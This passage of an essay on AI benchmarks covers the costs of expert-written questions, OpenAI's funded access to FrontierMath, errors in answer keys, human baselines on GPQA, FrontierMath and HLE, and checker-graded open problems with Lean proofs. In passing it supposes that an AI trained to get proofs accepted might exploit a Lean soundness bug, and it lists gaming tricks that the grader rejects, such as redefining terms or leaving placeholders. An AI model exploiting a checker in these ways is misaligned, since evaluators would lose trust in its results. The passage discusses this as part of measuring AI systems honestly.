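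As c rises, easy items stop contributing, and the maker must replace them with items near the new level of ability. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of an item, C(θ), rises ever faster with its difficulty, so each equal advance in AI adds more to the cost of a replacement than the last. They attribute this to the scarcity of people who combine deep knowledge of a field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. They argue that ten thousand less expert writers, whose questions would mostly be too easy, could not replace a hundred of these people.

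In the last part of the model, a benchmark's maker bears the cost, but rival developers, regulators and customers can all use the published scores. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a benchmark brings society a benefit of 4√I million dollars. Benefit minus cost is greatest when spending is $4 million. A maker who receives half of the benefit does best by spending $1 million, and one who receives a quarter does best by spending $250,000. The exact figures depend on the benefit formula, but a maker who receives only part of the benefit will spend too little under any formula the model allows.

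### Evidence that costs accelerate

The model assumes that cost accelerates with difficulty, so it can't be evidence that it does. Whether cost accelerates also depends on how difficulty is measured, and difficulty has no natural unit. Stretching the upper end of the difficulty scale would turn an accelerating curve into a straight line without changing any prices. Funders mainly need to know how fast the price rises over time, and GPQA, HLE and FrontierMath provide too few comparable prices to fit a curve.

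Esposito and Zhang support the assumption with pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for those in the upper quartile of task difficulty and scarce credentials, and near zero for routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

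The pay gap between the top and bottom quarters of difficulty is reasonable evidence that harder work pays better, but weak evidence that its cost accelerates. Showing acceleration would require evidence that each equal increase in difficulty raises pay by more than the last. The gap is also small compared with the price differences between benchmarks. If the easiest tasks paid no premium and the hardest paid 28%, an hour of the hardest work would cost 1.28 times as much as an hour of the easiest, whereas Tier 4's reward was 15 times HLE's $500 prize.

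The source also has problems. micro1 sells expert labour and gains if buyers believe experts are scarce. Esposito and Zhang's reference for the dataset is a paper still in preparation, so outsiders cannot yet check it. The tasks include training work as well as evaluation, and the link to writing benchmark questions is inferred from the tasks' difficulty.

Hourly rates seem to explain little of the rise in prices. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a company that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer demanding biology questions, which took about two hours each. GPQA's makers paid the same hourly rate in 2023.

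Rejected drafts are a better reason to expect the cost of a question to accelerate. If models solve 60% of an author's sound drafts, the author needs an average of 2.5 to get one that models can't solve. At 80% the author needs five, at 95% twenty, and at 99% a hundred. Authors can respond by making each draft harder, as Tier 4's contributors did, but then each one takes longer to write and check. The cost can therefore accelerate even if experts are plentiful and their pay stays flat. How fast it accelerates depends on how well authors can predict which questions models will fail, which nobody seems to have measured.

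### What OpenAI's funding bought

Epoch AI approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for FrontierMath, which is roughly what Esposito and Zhang's model would predict. An AI developer has more reason than most to pay for a hard test, because it can use the test on its own models before release. Owning the test and having exclusive access to it increase the developer's share of the benefit, but also give other people a reason to distrust the scores.

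Under the agreement, Epoch AI may test any company's models on the 300 problems OpenAI owns and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. This restriction protects the problems from contamination but keeps outside auditors from seeing the answer key. FutureHouse could audit HLE's public questions within six months of their release, but the extent of FrontierMath's errors became known only in 2026, when Epoch AI reviewed the set itself.

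Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model. Epoch AI then made the partnership public, but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions until a later statement. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell them, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically. It promised to inform future contributors before they took part, and the page for the 2025 symposium disclosed OpenAI's funding and access.

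Esposito and Zhang warn that companies can influence a benchmark just by choosing its items. A funder could favour subjects in which its own models do well, even without seeing any answers. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Tier 4's reward scheme may even have slightly disadvantaged OpenAI's models, because it selected problems that one of them had failed to solve.

Epoch AI withheld some solutions from OpenAI, which allows a partial check on whether access raised OpenAI's scores. For Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had every problem statement, so its staff or models could still have worked on the problems whose solutions it lacked. The Tier 4 check is stricter because Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems.

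GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point lead on the shared part of Tiers 1–3 is consistent with anything from a true disadvantage of about 4 points to an advantage of about 25. On Tier 4, the model did better on the withheld problems. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on those problems, and Epoch AI reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the withheld 20.

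The errors in the original answer key provide another check. A model that had memorised the shared solutions would have repeated their wrong answers and been marked correct, so it could have scored well above 58%, roughly the most a model could score by solving the problems itself. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the shared part of Tiers 1–3, and its overall score rose sharply once Epoch AI corrected the key, so large-scale memorisation is unlikely. But OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose between model versions or training methods. Neither check could detect this, because it would raise scores on shared and withheld problems alike.

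### Cheaper questions

AI tools can reduce several of these costs by drafting questions, trying to solve them and, as the FrontierMath review showed, finding errors that human reviewers missed. *FinInteract* (2026), a test of whether models can handle ambiguous questions about company filings, used models to write and verify its questions. About one candidate passage in nine produced an accepted question, for $0.31 in model fees.

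That figure leaves out the cost of having people spot-check 10% to 20% of the accepted questions. If each check took an expert 15 minutes at $100 an hour, checking 15% of the questions would add $3.75 per question, or 12 times the model fees. This would still be far cheaper than paying an expert to write the questions, but most of the cost would be human labour.

Questions can also be easier to write than to solve. *A2RBench* (2026) generates abstract puzzles by having a model design a rule and write code for it, so the program that makes a puzzle also supplies the answer. A new seed puzzle costs $0.19 and a variation on it $0.005, for an average of $0.016 per puzzle. The paper estimates that a hand-made puzzle from ARC, a well-known set of visual reasoning tests, costs $25 to $50. This estimate is based on assumed hours and pay, because ARC's makers have not published their costs. Variations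 on one rule are less informative than the same number of independent puzzles, because a system that finds the rule will probably solve them all.

The literature in advanced mathematics already contains many difficult results. *EternalMath* (2026) turns published theorems into questions with specific values and uses code to calculate the answers, so people only have to audit the output. Researchers have already done the hardest work, proving the theorems, and benchmark makers didn't have to pay for it. This is a serious objection to Esposito and Zhang's assumption, at least in fields where a program can calculate the answer. Benchmark makers still have to confirm that the theorem is correct as published, that the code matches it, and that a model cannot answer by looking up the result.

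Unsolved problems from the literature cost even less to collect because nobody has to supply an answer. However, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a mathematician must still confirm any solution the automatic checker accepts. Neither route helps much with treatment plans or legal arguments, because no program can calculate the right answer and an expert has to judge each response.

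## Whether a test can certify ability beyond its authors'

More money buys harder questions and better checking, but the answers still come from people. A sceptic can argue that this limits what an expert-written benchmark can *certify*, meaning what level of ability it gives us good enough evidence to conclude that a system has. The argument goes like this:

1. A score is the share of questions on which a system's response agrees with the answer key.
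2. The key is only as reliable as the people who wrote and checked it.
3. Where the system is right and those people are wrong, the system loses the point.
4. So a system that surpasses the authors loses points exactly where it surpasses them, and no score can show that it has done so.

The first three steps are sound. The fourth overlooks the different ways a system could surpass the authors: avoiding their mistakes, working faster, knowing more subjects, or solving problems they cannot solve. Only avoiding their mistakes loses the system points. Solving problems beyond them usually earns it none, because an author who can't solve a problem normally can't supply its reference answer, so the problem is left out of the test.

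### Two different models with the same score

Let a be the model's accuracy, k the accuracy of the key, and c the chance that they give the same answer when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on this share of the questions:

ak + (1 − a)(1 − k)c

Swapping a and k changes nothing. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore agrees with a 90% key exactly as often as a 90% model agrees with a 95% key. Out of 1,000 questions, the expected numbers are:

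| | Model 95%, key 90% | Model 90%, key 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 855 |
| Only the model right | 95 | 45 |
| Only the key right | 45 | 95 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |

The score is 85.5% in both cases, or up to half a percentage point more if some of the wrong answers coincide. The model is better than the authors in the first case and worse in the second.

The score can still rank models that are better than the authors. If 90% of the answer key is correct, a perfect model scores 90%, while a model that answers 95% of the sound questions correctly and matches none of the wrong keys scores 85.5%. The ranking can fail if a weaker model shares more of the authors' mistakes. With the same key, a model that answers 97% of the sound questions correctly and matches 2% of the wrong keys scores 87.5%, but one that answers 95% correctly and matches 30% of the wrong keys scores 88.5%. This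 is a real possibility for models that learned from the same textbooks as the authors.

A second expert's answers can distinguish the two cases in the table. *AI-Driven Review Systems* (2024) reprints the abstract of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, which presents a theory for estimating accuracy against unobserved true answers using only imperfect human answers. In a simple version of the idea, the key holds one expert's answers. A second expert of the same accuracy k agrees with the key about k² of the time, and a model of accuracy a agrees with it about ak of the time. The model is therefore more accurate than the experts if it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. The experts agree on 81% of the questions in the first case and about 90% in the second. The model agrees with the key on 85.5% in both, so it is more accurate than the experts in the first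 case and less accurate in the second.

Imperfect experts can, in principle, certify that a system is more reliable than they are. This assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose a shared misconception leads them all to the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest. Two experts then agree on 82.9% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly agrees with an expert on only 81%, so ranking by agreement places it below the experts, even though they are right on only 81% of the questions.

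### Questions built backwards from the answer

Step 2 of the argument assumes that an author has to solve a question to know its answer. For some questions, the author can start from the answer instead. For example, an author picks two prime numbers from a list, 1,009 and 2,003, multiplies them to get 2,021,027, and asks for the factors. Writing the question took one multiplication, but a solver who tries the primes in order needs 169 divisions to find a factor. With primes of about 300 digits each, a laptop can still do the multiplication at once, but no publicly known method can factor the product in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. The author couldn't solve that question either, but the answer key is certain because a number has only one set of prime factors.

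Test writers can also build other kinds of questions from known answers. They can differentiate a complicated function and ask for the original, or put a fault into a working program and ask where it is. A chemist can make a known compound, record its spectrum and ask what the compound is. A2RBench's generated puzzles work this way too.

These questions can certify depth, meaning the ability to solve something the author could not. This is the clearest counterexample to step 4, but it also has limits.

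An author who knows the answer to a question may still misjudge its difficulty. The product of 1,009 and 1,013 is 1,022,117, about half the size of the first example. A solver who notices that this equals 1,011² − 2² can factor it as (1,011 − 2)(1,011 + 2). An author who didn't know this method, which goes back to Fermat, might take the quick answer as evidence of extraordinary skill. Many systems can also run Python, which factors either number immediately, so at this size the question tests very little.

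If the grader compares responses with the planted answer, that answer also has to be the only acceptable one. A function has many antiderivatives that differ by a constant, and a program with a planted fault may have another fault that its author never noticed. When more than one answer is acceptable, the grader should check whether the response does what the question asked, for instance by differentiating a proposed antiderivative.

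The main limit is that most expert knowledge can't be tested with hard problems built from known answers. In medicine, for example, no one knows how to start from a correct diagnosis and generate a realistic patient whose diagnosis is certain but hard to find. A teacher can invent a case, but the symptoms then come from the teacher's own understanding of the disease.

### Authors have more time

An answer key can be better than its author's ordinary work because the author may spend days on a question that a system has to answer in minutes. Suppose an expert gets 90% of questions right on a single attempt. If the expert works through each question three separate times, makes independent errors, and keeps any answer reached at least twice, the key will be right about 97% of the time. A fourth attempt by the same expert would match that key on about 87% of the questions. A system that matches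 it on 95% is therefore more reliable than the expert working at normal speed.

A test whose answers an expert worked out with extra time can certify that a system is fast and reliable under time pressure. Both matter in practice because most professional work is done in one sitting. But the test gives little evidence about whether the system can do anything the expert couldn't do in a week. Extra time also corrects only some kinds of mistake. An expert who has misread a pharmacy standard will probably misread it every time they check it.

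Any claim about speed needs to include the time allowed. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* notes that OpenAI's o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and that people would probably do much better with more time than the competition allowed. It also cites related work on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off while people continued to improve. A system that beats specialists when both have an afternoon could therefore still do worse than them when both have a month.

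### Hundreds of specialists know more than one

No contributor to HLE could answer most of its questions. Besiroglu and colleagues likewise compared models on FrontierMath with "the collective prowess of the mathematics community", which no single mathematician has. A high score on a test that pools questions from many experts can certify broader ability than any one of them has.

However, a system can outscore every specialist on a broad benchmark without matching any of them in their own subject. If a benchmark covers 100 subjects equally, and each specialist correctly answers 90% of the questions in their own subject and 10% of the others, each specialist scores about 11% overall. A system that correctly answers 60% of the questions in every subject scores more than five times as high, but does worse than each specialist in that specialist's subject.

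To certify depth, evaluators would have to compare the system with specialists one subject at a time, which leaves few questions for each comparison. HLE's 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, so the average subject has fewer than 25. A system that answers 22 of 25 correctly has a 95% interval from about 70% to 96%, which would include the scores of both a mediocre specialist and an excellent one. Mathematics has many more questions than average, so the comparison would be easier there.

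### Experts can settle disagreements

When a model's answer differs from the key, specialists can read the arguments for both and decide which answer is right. Suppose they review the disputed questions in the table above and judge correctly 90% of the time whether the model's answer is right. After correction, the 95% model scores 94.6% and the 90% model scores 90.6%, a 4-point gap between models that had identical scores before. If the specialists judged no better than chance, both models would score 92.8%.

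The specialists need only judge competing arguments better than chance, even if the model is better at finding answers. The audits of FrontierMath and HLE suggest that they often can, since people confirmed many corrections that no reviewer had found unaided. Their judgments can certify that a model is more reliable than the test's authors. They can also certify greater depth in individual cases, when the specialists accept an argument that none of them had been able to find.

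Evidence can also show that a disputed answer in the key is correct. In several cases during Phan and colleagues' audits, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept, missed by the others, that confirmed the answer. After two rounds of audits and revisions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of HLE's public questions, though they don't treat all of these disagreements as errors.

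HLE deliberately includes questions based on its contributors' own experiments, which Phan and colleagues acknowledge are often hard for outsiders to verify. If a system's answer contradicts an unpublished observation, someone would have to repeat the experiment to settle the dispute, because the observation may be right even if the system's argument is excellent.

This method also fails when an argument is too difficult for the specialists to follow, or when it is wrong but persuasive, like some of the proofs that graders wrongly accepted. Like the audits, it misses errors when the system and the answer key give the same wrong answer.

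### What "above expert level" has meant

Claims that a system is above expert level are usually based on comparing its score with a human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined such claims for tests of language understanding and found many comparisons that favoured the systems or were otherwise unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence that language models of the time were superhuman, and that the same flaws made it impossible to claim that people were still better. Models have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't resolve the objection, which was to how researchers made the comparison.

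*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term and points out that exams such as the bar exam work for people because scores correlate with abilities the exam doesn't test. A law graduate who passes can usually also interview a client. Nobody has established the same link for AI systems, so even a fair comparison of scores may only show how well people and AI systems answer the exam's questions.

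*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* tries to make claims about AI ability more exact by asking how rare a person would have to be to match a machine, and expressing that rarity as an IQ score. For example, about one person in 750 has an IQ above 145. This method at least requires anyone making such a claim to state which people the system is better than. But with about 8 billion people alive, only one would be expected to match a machine rated near 195, so the scale ends there and can't rank two systems that both exceed everyone.

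### Human baselines on GPQA

GPQA's usual baselines, 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders, were measured on the wider set of questions. Zollicoffer and colleagues add that the figure for specialists rises to 74% after discounting mistakes the specialists identified in retrospect.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives both the specialists' and the outsiders' figures as scores on the Diamond subset, but neither can come from the validators' answers to those questions. The rule for selecting Diamond questions guarantees that the specialists score 100% and the outsiders at most 33.3%.

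A baseline from a benchmark's own validators is biased if their answers decided which questions to keep. Suppose all the questions are equally hard and any specialist has a 65% chance of answering one correctly. Two specialists will both be right on about 42% of the questions. If the makers keep only those, the validators will have a perfect score on the new set, but a new specialist would still get 65%. In practice, questions vary in difficulty and the easier ones are more likely to be kept, so a new specialist should score between 65% and 100%.

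The remedy is to test people who had no part in making the set. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company did this for its o1 model, recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and that o1 surpassed them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a press report that gives the experts' score as just under 70%, compared with 78% for o1. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether they answered only questions in their own fields.

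*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, assumes that the experts answered questions in all three sciences. If they answered every question in their own field correctly, their overall score of 69.7% would mean they scored about 55% in the other two. The post compares the claim made for o1 to calling a coding model superhuman because it beats a Python expert at questions about Java.

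OpenAI's experts seem more likely to have answered GPQA questions mainly in their own subjects than across all three fields. People answering outside their field scored 34% on GPQA, so someone who was perfect in one field and scored 34% in the other two would average 56%, well short of the 70% OpenAI's experts scored. GPQA's specialists weren't perfect even in their own fields. OpenAI may have recruited unusually good people, but that seems less likely.

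The average also combines very different scores. On a single attempt, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Without human scores for each subject, it isn't clear that o1 beat the chemists or the biologists. OpenAI claimed only that the model was more proficient at solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

Later models score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, which is good evidence, contamination aside, that they are more reliable on these questions than a single recruited specialist was. The blog post argues that GPQA can't measure superhuman performance because three experts working together should get everything right. People use "superhuman" to mean either better than one specialist or better than a small team covering all three fields, and the argument holds only for the second meaning.

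### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI held its competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. About 40 people competed in eight teams of four or five that mixed exceptional undergraduates with subject specialists. They had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could use the web and write code, but could not use generative AI.

Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, so it chose problems that favoured the participants. Seven were general questions that strong undergraduates could approach. The other sixteen were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the specialists who had signed up, but no team had specialists covering all four fields.

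The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems. Epoch AI worked out the human baseline in several ways, which give quite different answers:

| Problems | Average team | Solved by at least one team | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 in the competition | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| The 8 needing only undergraduate background | About 50% | 75% | About 50% |
| Competition results reweighted to the full set's mix of difficulty | About 30% | 52% | About 37% |
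| Full FrontierMath set | Not measured | Not measured | 19% |

o4-mini solved five of the 23 problems, and the average team solved between four and five. With so few problems, the model's 22% has a 95% interval from about 10% to 42%. Every problem it solved had also been solved by at least one team, so the result contains no sign of depth beyond the participants'.

Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it makes up for the missing specialists, but it gives people eight attempts and the model one. Epoch AI estimates human performance on the competition problems at 20% to 30%, between the two measures. For the full benchmark, it suggests 30% to 50%, based on the reweighted results. It doubts this method because the same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, when the model scored 19%. If reweighting inflated the human scores by the same proportion, the range would be about 15% to 27%.

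Errors in the answer key have the opposite effect, because a team could have solved a faulty problem correctly and received no credit. Epoch AI ran the competition more than a year before it corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. If the competition problems had the same error rate, about ten of the 23 were faulty. Dividing Epoch AI's range of 30% to 50% by the 57% of problems that were sound gives 53% to 88% on the corrected set. The same adjustment raises the lower range to 27% to 47%. Claude Fable 5's score of 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 is just inside the first range and far above the second. A new competition on the corrected problems would be more conclusive than further adjustments.

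The human baseline was also set under a tight time limit. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or about an hour each, far less than a specialist normally needs. Beating that baseline would show that a system is better than good mathematicians who have about an hour per problem. Epoch AI predicted that models would clearly exceed the human range by the end of 2025, and thought it very likely that they were already superhuman on the full set if their breadth of knowledge was counted.

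### No human baseline for Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues describe the early models' low scores on HLE as a gap between AI and "the expert human frontier", but they never measured expert performance. Each author presumably scores 100% on their own questions, because their answers are the key, and nobody has published scores for other specialists in the same subjects.

After the release, the organisers recruited students from leading American universities to audit the questions. They would have had a rough human score if they had recorded the students' answers before anyone compared them with the key, but they used the audits only to find errors. The 15.4% they published for their earlier, pre-release audits is the rate of disagreement that remained after discussion, so it measures the accuracy of the key more than the ability of the reviewers.

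A usable human baseline would need several specialists per subject who hadn't written or reviewed the questions, working under a stated time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommends much of this. A report should give the human results with their statistical uncertainty and describe any important differences between the human and model versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models or experts' judgement of what it means. By that standard, HLE scores can be used to compare a new model with an old one, but calling a model "expert level" on HLE would still rest on judgement.

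### Which versions of the argument survive

People can sometimes write tests that certify ability beyond their own. In some fields, they can start with an answer and build a question from it that they couldn't otherwise solve. Where specialists can judge disputed answers, they can also certify that a system is more reliable than the answer key, even though the original score couldn't show this.

A score against a fixed answer key can't show by itself whether the system or the key is better. This problem gets worse near the score ceiling, where most of the remaining disagreements may be errors in the key. To claim that the system is better, an evaluator needs further evidence, such as new specialists' answers to the same questions or a review of the disputed ones.

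Shared mistakes are a harder problem. If a whole field believes something false, its specialists will put it in the answer key and confirm it when they review the questions. They may reject a system's correct answer even after reading its argument. A new experiment or a formal proof could change their minds, but hearing from more specialists in the same field probably wouldn't. The problem is serious for questions about treating a poorly understood disease, but minor when the answer is an integer that anyone can recompute.

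GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 is strong evidence that it can solve almost any problem of the kind that several dozen mathematicians could pose, answer and put into a checkable form, across more fields than any one of them knows. It probably does so faster than they could. The score doesn't show whether Astra is a better number theorist than the number theorists who wrote the problems, because the most it could do on each question was reach the answer they already had.

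## Tests whose answers nobody holds in advance

A question doesn't need a reference answer if there is another way to check the response. In 2019, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three whole numbers, one of them negative and each 17 digits long, whose cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians had looked for such numbers for decades, but anyone with a computer can confirm the result almost instantly. The sceptical argument is much weaker against a test made of problems like this, because a system's answer can be marked correct without matching anyone else's.

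### Unsolved problems with answers a program can check

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI launched in full in July 2026, contains about 50 unsolved math problems. Working mathematicians propose them, and an editorial board of three other mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, judges whether a solution would matter. Each problem asks for a specific object, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm. A program written for that problem, called a verifier, checks whether a submitted object has the required properties. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on variants of the problems that have known solutions.

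The problems fall into four tiers based on how much mathematicians would care about a solution, which may be only weakly related to how hard it is to find. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher in the area. A "Major Advance" would get attention across a broad field such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" could rank among the year's best results in any field of mathematics.

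The first AI solution came in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it. Brian had placed the problem in the lowest tier, although it was seven years old and the tier's definition now requires an older one. Barreto and Price, who wrote the prompts, probably didn't contribute much of the mathematics, since GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all solved the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's test software.

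If a verifier checks an exact property, a pass shows that the system is right. But some verifiers check only for strong numerical evidence, which can be misleading. For example, e raised to the power π√163 agrees with a whole number to 12 decimal places but isn't one. HorizonMath, a similar set of 101 problems, accepts a formula if its value matches a high-precision reference, and uses a language model to reject responses that just copy in the number. Verifiers can also miss correct solutions, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Epoch AI removed two of the Open Problems in July 2026 for this reason.

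Failures are harder to interpret, because a problem may have no solution that its verifier can accept. For example, no three whole numbers have cubes that add up to 13. A cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so three cubes can't add up to a number that leaves a remainder of 4, as 13 does. A verifier built to check three numbers can't accept this proof, so any system given the problem would fail, however good it was. Epoch AI's rough guess is that 10% to 40% of the Open Problems have no solution a verifier could accept, which would put the highest possible score somewhere between 60% and 90%. Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for the set, and it retires each problem once someone solves it.

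The format also excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems require a proof that something holds in every case. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Romik gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. The benchmark could accept a counterexample to it but not a proof.

### Formal proof as a grader

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. He wrote it in the language Lean, and at about 17 million lines it is too long for anyone to read. Romik had expected AI's breakthrough proofs to stay fairly short for at least another year. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the day after the proof was released, certified that it was correct.

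They could do this so quickly because a Lean proof spells out every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. It applies fixed rules of logic, so the outcome doesn't depend on whether the author is a person or whether anyone understands the argument.

People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement that experts had reviewed carefully. Volunteers copied it into a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes his own check at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard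 axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one, neither of which found an error.

Checking proofs with more than one kernel is a sensible precaution. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind that could let Lean accept a proof of something false. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find and exploit one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

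A formal proof is therefore excellent evidence that a theorem is true, even if no human could have found the proof. It is weaker evidence about the AI system that helped find the proof. Alpöge's proof, for example, doesn't show how much he contributed and how much Claude did.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 has a similar weakness. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company gave 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and claimed to have solved 372 of them, or 9%, including 127 with formal proofs. It did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland, one of the two who found the cubes for 42, responds to OpenAI's account of how the model worked. He advises treating claims that a single agent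 solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the result.

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three papers, all without Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking helps, because one mistake caused all three retractions and most of the papers had no Lean code anyway. Xena adds that in many cases nobody had yet systematically tested whether the code proved what the paper claimed.

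### FrontierMath Erdős

Evaluators who want to measure AI systems themselves have to give each one the same problems under the same conditions and report the failures. FrontierMath Erdős does this with 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, chose them from the 652 that were still open. He looked for problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

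One of Erdős's problems dates from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set's largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The ratio of the largest number to 2ⁿ is 0.5 for {1, 2, 4, 8} and about 0.44 for {3, 5, 6, 7}. The best earlier construction, which used larger sets, had lowered it to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the ratio can be arbitrarily small if the set is large enough.

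In the benchmark run, each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, Python, algebra software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To earn the point, it has to submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

A program called Comparator then checks the submission in a separate environment that the model can't reach. It rejects submissions that prove a slightly different statement, redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial, or fill a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished work.

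Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, numbers 74 and 126, and four other models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Astra also disproved the 1931 conjecture during this run, but it spent $405, which was over the limit. The overspend was possible because Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's spending at a cheaper model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards and didn't count that solution.

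Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups. Including the benchmark run, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sets with different sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 (colouring infinite graphs) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
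| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (graphs that avoid a given pattern) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions.

The benchmark scores barely separate the models. Astra's 3% has a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%, and a score of zero is consistent with a success rate of up to 5%. The repeated attempts are more informative. Outside the benchmark run, Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all eight attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models made eight attempts at these problems between them and failed every time. The set-ups varied, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

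It is harder to tell how far the other problems are beyond Astra. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, two to five per problem, and none succeeded. If Astra could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of these with more attempts.

### What people still have to do

Bloom admits that his selection reflects his own taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, in which the sums of any two members are all different, and one good idea might solve several of them. Three of the 68 conjectures come from the question of how many colours are needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. A model that proved one could then disprove the other two, and solving all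 three would earn 4.4%, more than Astra's total score.

Someone also has to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Google DeepMind's library of formal conjectures supplied 50 of the statements. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch was still looking for more expert reviewers when it announced the benchmark. AI found errors that human reviewers had missed in 11 of 50 translations of the *Annals of Mathematics* theorems described earlier. Erdős's problems are usually simpler to state, so the error rate here is probably lower.

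Even a careful translation into Lean can require a choice about what the problem means. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on a problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the statement under one definition of density and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third. Lean can check the proofs, but a mathematician has to decide which definition Erdős had in mind.

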